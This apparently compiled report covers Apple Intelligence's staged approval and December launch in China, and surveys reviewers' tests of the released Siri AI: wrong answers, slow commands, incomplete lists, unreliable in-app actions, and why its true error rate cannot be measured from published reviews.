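In China, Apple needed official approval before it could offer any of its AI features. Apple Intelligence had been unavailable there since its first release elsewhere in 2024. China restricts foreign AI technology, so Apple had to work with the Chinese companies Alibaba and Baidu (ChinaTechNews, *Apple Intelligence Coming to China in December With iOS 27.3*, 2026).

China approved Apple Intelligence in stages. *Apple Intelligence finally gets regulatory approval in China* (Tate, 2026) reported the first clearance on 15 July, but Apple needed further approvals before it could launch. In mid-October, the industry ministry published licence records that listed three AI models for the iPhone Duo, Apple's folding phone. One was from Apple and two were from Alibaba.

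Cook, by then Apple's executive chairman, said in Shanghai on 15 October that China had approved Apple Intelligence. According to China Daily's *Apple Intelligence approved for China, Cook says in Shanghai* (2026), he expected a test version that month and said the AI-powered Siri would not be in the first release. The test version arrived slightly late, on 3 November, in the first beta of iOS 27.3, according to AppleInsider's *Apple Intelligence arrives in China via iOS 27.3 developer beta* (2026).

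Apple has confirmed that Apple Intelligence features will be released to the public in China in December, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple Intelligence features for China scheduled for December public release* (2026). Users will get writing tools, live translation, photo clean-up, and summaries of emails and notifications. They will also be able to type to Siri, which people elsewhere have been able to do since 2024. Alibaba's Qwen model will replace ChatGPT for broader questions. Requests that need a server will go to machines in China instead of Private Cloud Compute, and phones sold in mainland China will download software that filters content. These phones will keep the Chinese version when their owners travel abroad.

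Siri AI is not included, and Apple has given no date for it in China. Apple has cited regulatory requirements without naming the obstacle, but Google's part in Siri AI's models is probably one reason. Replacing ChatGPT with Qwen is much easier than replacing Google's part would be, because ChatGPT was always a separate service.

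## Does the released Siri still have the faults found in testing?

The released Siri still has some of the faults found in testing. Since Apple released Siri AI on 14 September, reviewers have mostly praised its answers and its searches of their personal data. They have complained about slow replies to simple commands and in-app actions that work only some of the time. No published review seems to describe Siri cutting off a fast speaker, but few of the reviewers' tests could have revealed that fault.

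The technology writer David Pogue ran the most extensive test of the released version, giving it 125 requests in the week it came out. Six Colors' *David Pogue tests Siri AI* (2026) quotes him calling it "a life changer". Jason Snell, who wrote the Six Colors post, agreed that Siri AI "really works" and mentioned "a few failures" among the results. Pogue then published *A Day in the Life of Siri AI* (2026), a log of what he had asked his iPhone and Apple Watch over a busy 24 hours. In *Siri Successes and Failures* (2026), the podcaster podfeet described what had and hadn't worked on an iPhone, a Watch and a Mac in October.

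Reviewers tested the summer betas for longer and in more detail, but Apple was releasing a new beta about every two weeks, so some of the faults they found in Siri AI between June and August may have been gone by September.

### Wrong answers and error messages

Pogue's log contains 14 requests up to Thursday evening, and Siri did what he wanted in 12 of them. For example, it told him which three sisters in Greek myth shared an eye and worked out the length of a drive with a stop on the way. One of the two failures came when he asked for the closest food of any kind. Siri sent him to a vending machine, and the location was correct, but the machine was inside a locked government building.

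In June, a reviewer for the Apple news site Cult of Mac tried the first developer beta on an iPhone and a Mac. His article, *I tested the new Siri AI against Apple’s claims* (2026), reports that he repeated Apple's three biggest keynote demonstrations with his own questions, and that Siri did as well as in Apple's examples nearly every time. It found a concert in Detroit, set a reminder for the ticket lottery and compared two computer brochures from the 1980s. But it missed a concert in Germany, as ChatGPT did, and mistook a sports arena in Athens, Ohio, for an art museum in Athens, Georgia.

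Nick Heer of the blog Pixel Envy used the same beta to repeat requests he had tried on the old Siri in 2018. According to *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* (2026), the old version always had trouble with his request for a romantic Italian restaurant "near my office", and the new one handled it flawlessly.

Siri also often failed that summer without giving a reason. In *Siri AI broken* (2026), a thread on Apple's developer forum, a user asked for the date of the next Friday the 13th. The answer was 13 November, but Siri replied "Uh oh, something went wrong". Another developer reported having the same problem since the first beta. An Apple engineer asked for a retest on the fourth beta, released on 20 July, and then for a bug report.

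Federico Viticci of MacStories saw this message "very often" during a month with the betas. It seemed to appear more when Siri took longer over a request, according to MacStories' *Siri AI and Apple's Trickle-Up Strategy*. None of the failures podfeet described in October was of this kind. That is hopeful, but one user's experience can't show that Apple has fixed the problem.

Reviewers disagree about how capable Siri's underlying models are. *iOS and iPadOS 27* (Viticci, 2026), a review published on release day, called them "subpar compared to the competition" and preferred ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. The blog post *The New Siri AI*, written during the beta period, found Siri "reliably intelligent" and good enough to replace other chatbots in everyday use. Viticci works with AI agents all day and expects more of an assistant than most iPhone owners do.

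Needless handovers to ChatGPT, another fault reported in February, have attracted little comment since the release. TechRadar's *I finally got Siri AI on my iPhone* describes them as a habit from before Siri AI, when Siri's standard response to almost anything interesting was an offer to ask ChatGPT.

### Slow replies to simple commands

The clearest complaints about the released version concern speed. Podfeet reports that when asked through an Apple Watch to open a garage door, the old Siri started opening it within a few seconds. Siri AI takes 5 to 10 seconds just to pass the command to HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling household devices.

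The blogger davep (2026) reported in *Siri is broken* that, ten days after the release, timers and reminders on an Apple Watch took about 20 seconds at best and more often did not work at all. Before the update, they had been almost instant. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, called the new Siri "really capable" but complained that it took several seconds to pause audio.

Searches can be much faster. Podfeet reports that Siri took a second or two, during a video recording, to find out whether an old donation to a software company had gone through. In July, Viticci photographed a ship, and Siri gave him its name about five seconds later. He estimated that ChatGPT would have taken 20 to 30 seconds, including the time to open the app and upload the picture.

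Apple's testers had complained in February that complex requests took too long, while these users are waiting for some of the simplest commands. Two of the three complaints involve the Watch, which needs a nearby iPhone to run Siri AI, so the connection between the two devices may cause part of the delay. Davep sometimes got a message that the main device was not available, which fits this explanation. The connection would not explain Heer's delay if he was using an iPhone. Siri AI may also be using a language model even for these simple commands.

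For some people, the new Siri is slower than the old one at the jobs they use it for most. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, compared a July beta with the old Siri for a couple of weeks and found the new version slightly slower, but not enough to be annoying.

### Interrupted speech

Podfeet reports the most similar problem in the released version. The Watch ignores a spoken command unless podfeet holds the crown down for a full second after speaking. Siri may be missing the end of the sentence, as it did in Apple's tests. But releasing a button can also tell a device to stop listening, so this may be a separate problem with the button.

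The lack of other reports is weak evidence that Apple has fixed the fault. Many published examples are typed requests, which Siri can't interrupt, and no reviewer seems to have tested fast speech deliberately. Speech recognition still causes trouble for some people. *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) includes complaints from Reddit users that Siri failed to register commands in certain accents.

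### Complex requests

Most evidence about complex requests comes from the betas. Gizmodo's *Apple F\*cking Did It* (2026) describes a month with the first three developer betas on an iPhone Air. The reviewer asked Siri to find things his father liked and draft an email to his mother suggesting one for Father's Day. Siri found that he had considered AirPods and wrote the email, but missed the part about sending it to her. The reviewer was still impressed because Siri had completed most of the task.

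In Cult of Mac's review, Siri recalled a dessert the reviewer had made and put it on a menu with dishes inspired by two baseball teams. The shopping list that followed was less useful, because it had ground beef for chili but none of the other ingredients.

Viticci had less success in July. He asked Siri to find his latest screenshot and frame it with a small program he had made in Apple's Shortcuts app. Siri picked the wrong screenshot and could not carry out the two actions in sequence. But it could set several independent timers with one command.

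Most of the requests in Pogue's September log needed only one search or action. The most demanding may have been "Send this to Nicki", which he said with a new photo on his screen. Siri recognised what "this" meant, found his wife among his contacts and sent her the picture. The photo command from February was similar, but also required a search and an edit. No published test seems to have repeated the full command on the released version, so it is unclear whether Apple has solved that problem.

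### Personal data

Reviewers have praised personal context most, the feature Gurman had thought most likely to be delayed. During Pogue's 24 hours with Siri, it found his flight time, his hotel membership number and an email about his wife's conference ticket. It also used his photos to name a barbecue restaurant from an earlier trip. It could not find a picture of him with Tim Cook, whom he had never named in his photo library, but it found photos of him at Apple Park when he asked for those instead.

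The summer results were much more mixed. Siri used the Gizmodo reviewer's notes and old messages to tell him which foods his girlfriend liked, but it sometimes mistook her for his sister when he asked for group photos. 9to5Mac's *Joanna Stern spent one week with new Siri AI* reports that Siri suggested well-chosen souvenirs for the journalist's children based on her messages. Viticci wrote that personal context had "literally never worked" in his examples. Siri could find his recent texts but struggled with older messages and emails.

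Techlicious also found Siri poor at retrieving past activity. Siri said there was no record of calls from a contact who had phoned several times in recent weeks, and it found none of several completed reminders about calling an accountant.

When podfeet searched for the old donation in October 2026, Siri found an email from July 2025, 15 months earlier, and a completed reminder from the same week. Siri had failed to do this for Techlicious in July 2026. Apple may have improved the search over the summer, or podfeet's phone may have had a more complete index. There is no similar report about past calls.

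Siri gave incomplete lists both before and after the release. In July, Viticci asked for his overdue reminders and got only some of them, and Siri cut the list short again after he objected. A Reddit user quoted by Stinson asked Siri in a supermarket for the remaining items on a shopping list. Siri left some out, which the user discovered only at home, and repeated tests gave the same "half-right response". This fault is worse than an error message because users may not notice that items are missing.

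### In-app actions

In June, few developers had added support for Siri AI to their apps. Tom's Guide's *I spent a week with Siri AI* describes a test of the developer beta on an iPhone 17 Pro. The reviewer asked Siri to order coffee and a doughnut through the delivery app DoorDash. Siri could not do it, though Google's Gemini had done it on a Samsung phone in a little over two minutes.

By October Siri was working better for some users. In *Siri AI beats Gemini at the thing that matters most*, Karandeep Singh (2026) used an iPhone alongside a Google Pixel in India. Siri added and managed tasks in the to-do app TickTick and put groceries in a basket in Blinkit, a delivery app. When he told Gemini to use TickTick, it put the task in Google's own app without asking. But Snell concluded from the failures Pogue encountered that Apple still needed to connect Siri to more apps, including Apple's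 own Health app.

Some Siri actions work on some days and fail on others, which missing support can't explain. Siri usually sends podfeet's messages through Telegram, but it sometimes replies that it can't send a Telegram. It also creates most reminders without trouble, but occasionally requires podfeet to unlock the iPhone first. Podfeet could find no pattern in these failures.

These failures closely match the unreliability Gurman described in February. Siri had similar trouble with Apple's own apps in the summer. When the Gizmodo reviewer asked Siri to rotate a photo, it opened the cropping tool and told him he could rotate the picture himself.

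### Why nobody knows the error rate

No independent test seems to have compared how many of the same tasks the released Siri AI and its rivals completed. The closest are *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and Google Gemini the same 10 questions* (Grabham, 2026), from June, and *I asked Apple's new Siri AI and ChatGPT the same 10 questions* (2026), from July, but both tested betas. Ten questions are also too few to measure reliability, because an assistant that got nine right could have a true success rate between about 55 per cent and almost 100 per cent.

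Pogue's log has the same weakness, since 12 successes in 14 requests are compatible with a true success rate of roughly 57 to 98 per cent. His set of 125 tests is large enough to give a narrower range. If Siri had passed 112 of them, for example, the range would be about 83 to 94 per cent. He published the results, so readers can count the actual passes.

Even these ranges assume that the requests are a random sample of what people ask. Pogue chose a hectic day to log because he wanted to show Siri's potential. The Gizmodo reviewer spent about two weeks learning what Siri could and couldn't do, and would probably have stopped asking for things that fail. Complaints on Reddit skew the other way, since people seldom post about requests that worked. Neither the reviews nor the complaints include every request, so nobody can calculate the overall failure rate from them.

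Results also depend on the user's apps, data and country, so reviewers who disagree could each be right about their own phones. In June, Bhutani (2026), in *I spent 48 hours comparing Siri AI to Gemini*, was impressed by Siri, while the Tom's Guide reviewer thought it nowhere near as capable as Gemini. Singh preferred Siri in October but noted that Gemini works with more services in North America than in India.

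For a useful test, a reviewer would put the same messages, contacts and apps on several phones, decide in advance what counts as success, and repeat each request many times. The results still would not show how much Siri has improved since February, because there is no published error rate for the version tested then.

### What "beta" tells users

Siri AI was still in beta on 9 November, and Stinson reported that Apple had given no date for a full launch. In June, MacRumors' *Hands-On With iOS 27's Siri AI* described Apple as "still refining" it. In November, Persaud (2026), in *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI*, thought it was better than the old Siri but clearly still in a testing phase, with "inconsistent bugs".

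Podfeet told Apple about a Mac fault in which selecting an old Siri conversation made unrelated apps open their windows. The fault was gone by the time macOS 27.2 was installed, though Apple may have found it without that report.

Users can't learn from the label which features are unreliable or how often they fail, for example that a shopping list may be incomplete but a flight time is probably right. Anyone with a supported device and language can join the waiting list where Siri AI is available, so the users are not just volunteers with spare phones, as they are with a developer beta. TechRadar's reviewer got access within days of the release. Users who find it worse than what they had can turn Siri off in the settings, turn it on again and choose Siri Classic.
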